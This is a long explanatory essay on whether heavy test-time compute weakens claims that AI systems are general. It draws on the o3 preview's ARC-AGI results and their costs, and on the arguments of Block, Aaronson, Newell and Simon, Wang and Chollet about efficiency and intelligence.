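# Should test-time compute count against claims that an AI system is general?

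## What test-time compute is and how the dispute arose

Test-time compute, often called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI system uses while working on a problem. Training compute is what a developer uses to build the model. Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by increasing training compute. Since OpenAI released o1 in September of that year, they have also raised scores by letting a trained model use more compute on each problem, sometimes hundreds of times more.

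The practice has started an argument about how to interpret the scores. Calling a system general means claiming that it can handle a broad range of problems, including ones that nobody prepared it for. Critics often hold that this claim is weaker if the system needs vast amounts of training data, but it is less clear whether needing vast computation on each problem weakens it too.

### How a model spends computation on a problem

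A language model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, by OpenAI's estimate. Producing each token takes many arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on two numbers. The model's size mostly determines the number of operations per token, so the basic way for a given model to use more computation on a problem is to produce more tokens. Methods for doing this differ in how they arrange the tokens.

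In the simplest arrangement, the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one fails. OpenAI shows users a summary of this reasoning but hides the raw text.

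Another way to use test-time compute is to run the model many times on the same problem. Each complete attempt is called a sample, and samples differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Multiple samples are of little use without a way to choose among them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, describe the common rules: take the majority answer, run candidate programs on test cases, or have a model read the candidates and pick one. A model can also make its attempts in sequence, by criticising and revising its earlier answer.

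OpenAI's results for o1 illustrate how test-time compute can raise scores. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The o1 model solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with the consensus of 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples and the system submitted the best. The rise from 12% to 74% reflects both new training and longer reasoning. The later gains came from drawing more samples and choosing among them better, without changing the model.

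Choosing among several attempts can also go wrong. Yang and colleagues gave five low-cost models a set of programming tasks and compared several ways of using extra computation with a single attempt. When each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples, 31 task results changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure. When each model wrote three programs and judged them itself, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points on average, although this method had a larger budget. The judging stage often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points without extra computation. A description of what a system did should therefore include how it used its computation as well as how much it used.

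The amount of test-time compute is hard to state. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the most direct measure, but outsiders can't calculate them for a model whose size the developer keeps secret. Researchers instead count tokens or samples, or report cost per task, which is the money spent running the system on one problem, usually at the provider's retail price. Cost is the easiest measure to compare with a person's wage, but it is also the least stable, because a provider can halve its price while the system does the same amount of computation.

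### Equal gains, multiplied costs

With the release of o1, OpenAI published a chart of the model's AIME accuracy against test-time compute. The points rise in something close to a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step to the right stands for a multiplication. As a formula, the pattern is roughly

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is the computation spent per problem, a is the score at one unit of computation, and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 10. Going from 50% to 60% then takes ten times the computation, and going on to 70% takes a hundred times the original amount. People in the field call this log-linear scaling.

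The formula cannot hold everywhere, since no score can exceed 100%. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the full curve as S-shaped, with a nearly straight stretch between about 20% and 80%. His main complaint is that people see a straight line on such charts as healthy progress, even though compute must grow exponentially to produce constant gains. OpenAI also left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could work out how quickly the required compute was growing.

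Within a day of o1's release, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, concluded from the chart that "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score" if the score depends on how much computation a system may use (*OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). In its own test of 400 public puzzles, an early version of o1 solved 21.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21%, but o1 took 70 hours and Claude took 30 minutes. ARC Prize held that a comparison of intelligence has to include efficiency, which it considered critical to the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's name for a system with the full breadth of human abilities. It added that a system that needs a hundred guesses to find the right answer only appears intelligent.

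At that point the matter was fairly academic, because o1 did badly on the puzzles anyway. Three months later another OpenAI model did well.

### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and the o3 preview

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the puzzles in 2019 in the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, and only an exactly correct output counts. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells and use at most ten colours. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a puzzle in which red line segments serve as mirror axes and the solver must draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them.

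Chollet designed the set to be hard to prepare for. Every puzzle is unique, and none requires language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. People find them easy. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced a harder successor, reports that two early testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. In a New York University study that Vahdati and colleagues cite, online workers averaged 77% on the public evaluation puzzles. Language models did far worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold in between.

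In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. The main test used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to check models that outsiders cannot download. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two levels of computation. The results appeared in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

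| Setting | Score | Samples per task | Tokens for all 100 tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | 6 | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| High compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |

ARC Prize put the difference in computation at about 172 times. Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples per task gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the extra computation went into making more attempts rather than longer ones. For each puzzle, the model produced the equivalent of about 43 million words at the high setting and 250,000 at the low one.

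The 172-fold increase in compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase if one draws a log-linear curve through the two results. Two results can't establish a curve, and gains normally shrink near the top of a scale. Still, the system had already reached most of its final score with six samples. Even that smaller run used two or three novels' worth of text for a puzzle that many people solve with little effort. At the high setting, each task cost thousands of dollars, according to estimates that ARC Prize has since revised more than once, while a person would do the work for about $5.

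OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles. That broke no rule, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page describes the training set as a playground for this purpose, and the 100 test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize had no untrained version to test, so nobody could tell how much of the score came from practice with the format. The later public release of o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It was a different model, with less test-time compute, no direct training on the puzzles and extra tuning for use as a product. Any of these differences could account for the drop, so the lower scores don't show how much the training had helped.

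ARC Prize called the preview's result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that brute force alone did not explain it, because no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores. In its view, o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen before, which earlier language models could not do. ARC Prize also said that o3 was not AGI, citing the model's failures and not its cost. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and early trials suggested that it might score under 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%.

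Ord was less impressed, because o1 and o3 had never run at matching levels of computation. The low setting of o3 used more than ten times as much as the low setting of o1, and the high setting more than a thousand times as much. Ord thought o3 was probably better for the same money, but he considered the published data only weak evidence of this. His objection is about how much o3 improved on o1. It doesn't change the fact that a machine had solved most of a set of unpublished puzzles.

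Later models have largely solved ARC-AGI-1 at much lower cost. Vahdati and colleagues recorded 93% at $1.88 a task in early 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* page listed several models at 98.5% by November of that year.

### Less general, or only more expensive?

Falling prices removed the embarrassment over one benchmark, but they did not settle whether a system that reaches human-level results on new problems only through heavy computation is less general or only more expensive. The o3 preview had raised this question, and it comes up again whenever a new kind of problem can be solved only with a very large budget.

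"Heavy" computation has to be judged against a reference point. A system uses more computation to write a whole software library than to fix a typing error, but nobody counts that against it, since a person would also work longer on the library. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws the distinction by measuring the AI's cost as a fraction of what a person's work on the same task would cost. If the fraction stays level as tasks grow, the system is just doing bigger jobs. The o3 preview is a case of inference scaling, because its cost per puzzle was many times a person's.

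ARC Prize's statements can support either answer. Its report on o3 said that "such generality comes at a steep cost", which accepts that o3 is general and treats the cost as a matter of economics. Yet its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page states that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The answer depends largely on which resource a system must use efficiently. o3's 43 million words per puzzle count seriously against it if that resource is computation, but hardly matter if it is experience, in which case the 300 training puzzles matter a good deal.

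The familiar objection that AI systems need too much data is more clearly linked to generality. In its report on o3, ARC Prize described earlier language models as stores of small programs absorbed from human text. It said they could reach any level of skill at any task given suitable training data, but could not adapt to something new. Vahdati and colleagues similarly note that the winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A system that needs many examples of a kind of problem before it can solve one will fail wherever those examples don't exist, so its need for data limits the range of problems it can solve.

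Needing a lot of computation does not limit breadth in the same direct way. On each test puzzle, the o3 preview had the same few example grids that a person gets, and it usually found the rule. It used up processor time, which anyone with the money can buy more of. But under the log-linear pattern, each further gain multiplies the bill, so a somewhat harder set of problems may need a hundred times the computation, and the next set a hundred times that. At some point nobody can pay, and a system that could solve a problem only with more computation than anyone can afford is hard to tell apart from one that cannot solve it.

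## The case that heavy computation counts against generality

Some people hold that a system that needs heavy computation is less general, because being able to do something includes being able to do it with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC Prize (2025) took this position when it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It wrote that high scores alone do not define intelligence, and that the efficiency with which a system's abilities are "acquired and deployed" is "a crucial, defining component". This standard covers learning, the subject of the familiar complaint about training data, but the word "deployed" extends it to the computation a system uses after training.

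ARC Prize supported the extension with an argument about brute force, which means trying possibilities one by one without insight into which are likely to work. For example, a program could write out every possible rule for transforming a grid, shortest first, and test each on the example pairs until one fits. ARC Prize accepted that brute force could solve its puzzles given unlimited time and resources, but it denied that this would be true intelligence, which it said is about "finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively". It also excluded from the new test sets every puzzle that contestants had solved in a 2020 competition, because it considered those puzzles vulnerable to brute force.

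Few people would call exhaustive search intelligent. But it differs from a person's way of solving a puzzle in two respects, because it uses a lot of computation and has no insight into which possibilities are likely to work. We can't tell from this example which difference disqualifies it. If it's the lack of insight, then heavy computation doesn't count against a system that searches with insight.

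In a thread on X in April 2025, Toby Ord (2025) pointed out that the 43 million words the o3 preview wrote per puzzle at its high setting were close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that Ord's ten-year-old child could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes. Ord granted that the model's approach was "something", but "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

The comparison measures the machine's effort in words and the child's in minutes, but a brain does much work in four minutes that never comes out as words. Ord also chose the run that used more text of the two, though even the smaller one used a strangely large amount for something a child finds easy. Deciding whether this counts against generality takes a further argument, and philosophers had worked on a similar one long before reasoning models existed.

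### A machine that looks everything up

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine passes if a human judge, conversing with it by typing, can't tell it from a person. Many people took this to mean that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever the judge types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to refute that view by describing a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

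The machine's programmers list every sequence of sentences that two parties could type in an hour, and keep the sequences in which the second party's replies make sense. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine looks for sequences that begin with A, B and C. It can go on like this for the whole hour and pass the test. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence on display belongs to its programmers.

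Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. Block assumed that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Each further sentence makes the list 10¹⁵ times longer.

This growth is arguably what is wrong with the machine. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, a method is polynomial if its requirements grow like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and exponential if they grow like 2ⁿ. When n rises from 10 to 100, n² rises from 100 to 10,000, while 2ⁿ rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰. Computer scientists generally treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible.

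The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), describes how several writers used this distinction against John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. These critics replied that Searle's readers were picturing something like a giant lookup table, which could not fit in the universe. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, they argued, one would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason in order to explain its success. On this view, efficiency is evidence of understanding, because a system that can't store every answer must have some way of working answers out.

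This is probably the best philosophical support for ARC Prize's position, but Aaronson does not endorse it. He finds the reply to Searle "extremely interesting", since it would make having a mind depend on whether the resources required grow polynomially or exponentially, but he is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter". He uses the lookup table only to argue that anyone who says no computer will ever pass the test has to argue about the resources it would need, because the table is finite and a computer could therefore pass in principle.

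Block also considered and rejected the efficiency diagnosis. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly while averting an exponential explosion. Block saw problems with two readings of "averting". If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of the list might qualify, at least for short tests. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that would explode on longer problems. Block also described a machine that simulates every particle in a person's body and so types whatever the person would type. He thought this machine arguably unintelligent too, even though the computation it requires need not explode as the conversation goes on.

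Block thinks the list machine lacks intelligence because its processing is too simple, whatever the size of the list. His argument therefore supports only part of ARC Prize's case. If he is right, good performance does not prove intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its answers. But Block would judge a system by how it works, not by what it costs to run. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even the claim that performance is not enough to judge intelligence, replying that the machine's linguistic behaviour alone shows that it lacks intelligence.

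Block's machine needs a lot of memory but can run with hardly any computation. In one version he describes, it stores the conversations as a branching tree and follows one branch per reply. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. A rule that penalised only test-time compute would therefore rate this machine highly, even though it only looks up stored replies. The efficiency argument has to count every resource a system uses, including what its makers put into it beforehand.

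A different passage in Aaronson's essay may support ARC Prize's case better than the lookup table does. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Anyone could write a program guaranteed to find the next prime after it within a calculable number of steps, yet nobody would say that we know that prime. Aaronson says this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number but none for the second. He suggests that much everyday talk of knowledge also depends on efficiency. Someone who knows Spanish, for example, can answer an open-ended range of questions "in a reasonable amount of time".

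If Aaronson is right, words for abilities already imply a rough time limit. Without one, generality would be very easy to claim, because a short program that tries every possible answer can "solve" any problem whose solutions it can check. So the idea of a general problem-solver has to include some limit on resources. This leaves open where the limit lies, and whether it should be based on the resources a person would need.

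### Intelligence as a way to avoid search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, put computing resources at the centre of their account of intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the published version of their Turing Award lecture, they describe a problem as a test that recognises solutions and a generator that proposes candidates. Solving the problem means searching for a candidate that passes the test. If every step towards a solution offers ten choices, each additional step makes the search about ten times larger. They concluded that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential ...".

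Newell and Simon illustrated this with the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement and, after an immense search, find that none works. A cleverer solver notices that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon would have given a system that found this argument "high marks for intelligence". There was a similar contrast in chess, where programs of the time examined as many as a million branches before a move, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred.

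On this account, a large search shows that the solver lacked the knowledge that would have made the search unnecessary. A system that writes 43 million words about a children's puzzle looks like the program shuffling dominoes, but whether o3 was searching blindly is an empirical question.

Newell and Simon said that selective methods usually only postpone the explosion, which is the weaker reading of "averting" in Block's dilemma. They defined general intelligent action as behaviour with the same scope as human action, "within some limits of speed and complexity". Their definition therefore limits time and computation to what is practical, but it doesn't require a system to match a person's use of either. They also thought brute force was an unpromising route to good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with far more search than any person could manage.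 Deep Blue still wasn't general because it could do nothing except play chess, and the amount of searching it did was irrelevant to that.

The computer scientist Pei Wang goes further and makes scarcity part of the definition of intelligence. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that a mind learns most of its solutions from experience, revises them over time, and must work with whatever knowledge and resources it has. This definition excludes exhaustive search with unlimited resources, as ARC Prize's argument requires, because a system that can try everything has no shortage to adapt to.

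But no real system has unlimited resources. Even with a large budget, the o3 preview failed one puzzle in eight. Wang's definition allows a system a large budget, as long as its problems can exceed it. How the system handles the shortage matters more, and here the o3 preview was unimpressive. The testers fixed the number of attempts in advance, so the system made as many on the easiest puzzle as on the hardest, whereas a person who sees the rule at once stops looking for it.

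Wang also sets conditions for a good definition of intelligence that cause some trouble for ARC Prize. The definition must apply to ordinary people without depending on traits only humans have, which would rule out non-human intelligence by definition. Requiring a machine to use as few resources as a human brain comes close to breaking this condition. The definition must also be exact, and "efficiently" is not exact without a figure. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) question the emphasis on scarcity. They accept much of Wang's account but would give success at tasks a somewhat larger role, partly because that is closer to how people speak of intelligence in animals and human experts. We still call a mathematician an expert if a proof took seven years.

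### Exploding costs and high costs

Most of these arguments rely on the computation growing much faster than the problem does. It is much less clear that they apply to a system that needs some fixed multiple of a person's computation. For example, suppose that a problem has n steps and that a system guesses each step correctly half the time. If the system can only check complete solutions, it needs about 2ⁿ tries on average, but if it can check each step before going on to the next, it needs about 2n.

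| Steps in the problem | Tries when guessing complete solutions | Tries when checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 80 |

If computation became a thousand times cheaper, the system that guesses complete solutions could handle problems with ten more steps for the same money, but no longer ones. A third system might cost a thousand times as much as a person on every problem, whatever its size. After the same fall in price, it would cost the same as a person on every problem. Its range was already as wide as a person's, and only its price kept people from using it.

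Aaronson thinks the gap between polynomial and exponential growth in computation is philosophically useful because it remains when the equipment changes. He considers small gaps, such as that between n steps and 2n steps, "too sensitive" to "mundane" modelling choices and to the details of technology, which is a reason not to base philosophical arguments on fixed multiples.

The cost estimates for the o3 preview support his point. Ord's thread records that ARC Prize first estimated the low setting at $20 a puzzle, then raised the figure to $200 because OpenAI was charging ten times what ARC Prize had assumed for an older model used as a guide. In December 2025 ARC Prize repriced the run again at $80 per million tokens, or about $27 a puzzle. The cost of human testers is also uncertain. ARC Prize paid them about $17 a task, including a fee for turning up, but believes the true cost could be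 as low as $2 to $5. Depending on the figures used, the low setting cost about the same as a person or a hundred times as much, even though the system did exactly the same thing in every case.

The high setting cost far more than a person at any of these prices. Ord put it at about $30,000 a puzzle by applying ARC Prize's tenfold increase to an earlier estimate of $3,000, while the December price gives about $4,600. But even a thousandfold gap can be temporary. In his Forethought essay of January 2025, Ord estimated that the cost of running AI was falling about fourfold a year, and that o3's result would therefore become as cheap as human work in about five years. Cheaper models reached that point in early 2026, after little more than one year. If the high price had made o3 less general, then price cuts and better engineering could make a system more general, which would be strange.

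The log-linear curves described earlier show computation rising exponentially with the percentage of problems solved, which is different from the size of a problem. Ord calls an exponential rise in computation "the characteristic signature of brute force", though he adds that refined methods sometimes show it too. But a log-linear curve alone can't show that a system uses brute force, because the slope depends on the choice of puzzles as well as on the solver. If a benchmark's easiest puzzle takes 1 unit of computation and its hardest takes 10,000, with the others evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, a solver's score will rise by 25 points for every tenfold increase in computation, however the solver works. A person whose effort varied as widely from puzzle to puzzle would produce the same straight line.

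A critic can answer that a system needing a thousand times a person's resources on an easy puzzle is probably missing something the person sees, and that this will hurt it more on harder puzzles. The first results on ARC-AGI-2 fitted this prediction. The average human tester scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview's low setting would fall from 75.7% to about 4%, and that the high setting might reach 15 to 20% at thousands of dollars a task. If the system only needed a fixed multiple of a person's resources, its score would not fall so far while people's scores barely changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ARC Prize designed the new puzzles around the weaknesses of reasoning models, and the o3 figures are estimates from puzzles that the two benchmarks share. Later models have also done far better. Still, this seems to me the critics'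 best argument, because it treats heavy computation on easy problems as evidence about harder ones.

The defenders' best answer is that the computation people need also grows explosively on some problems. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that humans can efficiently solve the problems that complexity theorists call intractable, including large Sudoku puzzles and planning shortest routes. If such growth on some problems ruled out generality, nobody would be general. The critics therefore have to show that a system's computation grows explosively on problems where a person's does not. Showing that the system needs a constant multiple of a person's computation is not enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Ord himself compares test-time compute to giving an employee more time to draft and revise a report. An employer might prefer a faster worker, but would not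 conclude that the slower one can do fewer kinds of work.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. The lookup table is a reason not to credit a system with any thought. Using a fixed multiple of the computation bears at most on the comparative sense, in which a quick solver ranks above a slow one. ARC Prize's description of efficiency as "a crucial, defining component" of intelligence covers both senses, but the example of unlimited brute force supports it only in Block's sense.

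The way a system's costs change relative to a person's as the work gets harder would show whether it is less general or only more expensive. In his Forethought essay, Ord asks developers for a similar comparison, with human performance plotted on the same chart as the AI system's. He argues that moving a system's performance curve sideways by a constant factor is not usually great progress, whereas a steeper slope or a higher ceiling would be. He reproduces a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that plots human and AI performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human curve climbs more steeply than those of the language models, which included o1-preview and several versions of Claude. On those tasks, extra time helped people more than it helped the models of 2024, so the models were not simply slower by a fixed factor.

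## The case that only data and experience should count

Some people would count a system's heavy need for data against it, but not its heavy need for computation. This view came up in an exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The exchange began on 22 November 2025, when Yarrow Bouchard posted the essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, arguing that large language models had made no progress on six problems that stand between current AI and AGI.

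Data efficiency was one of the six. Bouchard's example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, about 18.5 years of continuous play if a game lasts ten minutes, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Another of the six was generalization, by which Bouchard meant coping with things the training data hardly covers. A system can do many things without it. DeepMind's MuZero plays 57 Atari games, but according to Bouchard it couldn't play a 58th.

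Two days later a commenter called tobycrisford objected that o3's human-level result on ARC-AGI-1 was at least some progress on both problems. Bouchard replied that the result had seemed exciting until Ord's thread showed how many words and how much money the o3 preview had used on each puzzle. The commenter then argued that if a model can do a task only after training on a huge number of examples, it is fair to compare it unfavourably with people and attribute its success to memorisation. In the commenter's view, it is harder to justify dismissing a model for needing a lot of test-time compute, mainly because nobody really knows how much computation people use. The commenter would not be surprised if AGI needed a great deal of computation, and thought this would not make it any less AGI.

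The commenter also pointed out that, in the high-compute run, o3 made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle and compared them before submitting an answer. It did not, as is commonly assumed, keep guessing until someone told it that it was right. The commenter argued that comparing even a trillion attempts by GPT-3 would not have yielded the right answer, so o3 must have been better at generalizing.

Bouchard accepted that some generalization had taken place but considered it minor, since every deep learning system since 2012 has had a little. AlexNet, an image classifier from that year, would do better than chance on a photograph of a dog in a party hat. Bouchard wrote that almost any new ability technically counts as better generalization, yet the image classifiers of 2025 are no closer than those of 2015 to seeing as well as people do. Climbing a tree likewise brings someone nearer to the Moon without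 helping them get there. Bouchard saw o3's scores as an interesting science project rather than real progress towards general intelligence.

This reply doesn't answer the commenter's point about data and computation. Bouchard thinks o3 generalizes only slightly better than earlier systems, and could think so even if o3 had cost a cent a puzzle. But the commenter's main reason isn't very strong either. It depends on our ignorance of the brain, and would fail if someone showed that people solve these puzzles with little computation. The view that only data and experience should count needs an argument that doesn't depend on how the brain works. François Chollet's definition of intelligence comes close to providing one.

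### Chollet's formula

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) begins by criticizing researchers for measuring progress in AI by skill at particular tasks. Developers can raise that skill by building in knowledge of the task or training on more data, without making the system any better at handling new situations. Chollet's example is a program that stores situations together with suitable actions and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, though it hardly generalizes at all.

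Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 was much like this. OpenAI Five beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start, what it experienced while learning, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience.

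Chollet's definition separates the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from what it produces by learning, which he calls a skill program. During training, the intelligent system gets situations from a task, along with feedback, and writes skill programs. The last skill program then runs on new situations on its own, and the program's average score is its skill. In an ARC puzzle, the intelligent system works out a rule from the example grids. That rule is the skill program, and it can transform any further grid.

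Chollet measures everything else by program length. The algorithmic complexity of an object, H, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a row of a million random digits has high complexity. H(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A given B as input, so it is small if B contains most of the information needed to produce A.

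Let S be the shortest skill program that does well enough on some task, and suppose that S is 1,000 bits long. The task's *generalization difficulty* is the share of S that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly:

difficulty = H(S | shortest training solution, initial system) / H(S)

If a task's solution takes 1,000 bits and the shortest training solution is missing 500 of them, the difficulty is 0.5. Chollet gives an example in which points on a line are labeled true or false. The training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true, so the short rule "true if x is above 0" fits both. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded. If the shortest training solution already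 works on new cases, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

*Priors* are the share of S that the system contains before training:

priors = (H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S)

A system that starts with 200 of the 1,000 bits has priors of 0.2. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing many facts about history hardly matters on a grid puzzle.

*Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that the training data offers at each step. Chollet adds it up over all the steps and divides by H(S). Suppose H(S) is 1,000 bits and a lesson contains 300 bits of S. If the system absorbs the lesson at once, its experience is 0.3, and repeating the lesson adds nothing. If it absorbs the lesson only on the sixth showing, having taken in nothing before then, all six showings count and its experience is 1.8. A slow learner can therefore accumulate more experience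 than the whole solution contains.

For one task and one course of training, the score is

score = value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

where value is the importance that the evaluator gives to the task. The full formula averages this over all the tasks in a chosen range. It also weights each possible course of training by its probability, and courses that leave the system short of the required skill contribute nothing. With value and skill both at 1 and difficulty at 0.5, the example works out as follows:

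| System | Test-time compute | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns at the first showing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Learns at the sixth showing | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25 |
| Learns at the first showing, with more computation | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |

The thousandfold increase makes no difference because H depends on a program's length, not its running time. Extra computation can never lower the score, but it can raise it, for example by letting the system solve a task it would otherwise fail or learn from fewer examples. By this measure, the extra puzzles that the o3 preview solved with 172 times the computation raise its score, with no penalty for the computation used.

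The formula is hard to apply to a real model because no program can calculate H in general, and Chollet considers it impractical to quantify a system's prior knowledge in full. Scoring o3 would require knowing how much its training text and the 300 practice puzzles contributed to the rule behind each test puzzle. If they contributed a lot, o3 would score badly even though it saw only a few example grids per puzzle. So the formula doesn't establish that o3 was general, but it makes the 300 puzzles better evidence against o3's generality than the 43 million words.

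### Computation as an optional extra

After presenting his formula, Chollet listed other kinds of efficiency that one could add to it: the computation that skill programs use, the computation that the intelligent system uses, time, energy, and the risk that a learner runs while gaining experience. He expected these to become relevant in specialised applications, but he considered efficiency with information "the most actionable and relevant angle today" and noted that it often serves as a stand-in for efficiency with energy and risk. He also said that his definition was not the one true definition of intelligence. In 2025, ARC Prize made efficient deployment, which Chollet had listed as an optional addition, a required part of intelligence.

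This list's entry on skill programs mentions "inference-time computation", but that doesn't include the tokens a reasoning model writes while finding the rule behind a puzzle's example grids. Finding rules is the job of the intelligent system. Chollet says that an engine that looks at an ARC puzzle and outputs a solution program is an intelligent system, and only the solution is a skill program. In his terms, the o3 preview's search for a rule therefore belonged to the training phase of each puzzle, even though OpenAI had already finished training the model.

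Chollet thinks that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring a skill, and that the resulting program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. A system that works for a long time on an unfamiliar puzzle is going through the process he wants to measure, even if it does so wastefully, while one that has practised the puzzle beforehand may be able to skip it.

### Why data might differ from computation

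Suppose one student passes an exam because a friend leaked the answers, and another passes because the examiner allowed a week instead of three hours. The second student still worked out the answers, while the first has shown no understanding of the subject.

Training data can act like the leaked answers. If it includes the test problem or a close variant, a system can succeed by retrieving the solution, and the credit belongs to whoever solved the problem first. Computation can only work on what the system already has, which is its training and the problem in front of it, so no amount of thinking will reveal a stranger's telephone number. If a system solves a new puzzle by thinking for a long time, its earlier knowledge and the puzzle's examples must together have been enough to find the answer.

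Algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, makes this precise. If a 1,000-bit program runs with no other input, the complexity of its output is at most about 1,000 bits, whether it runs for a second or a billion years. Random choices along the way can add bits, but they carry no information about the puzzle.

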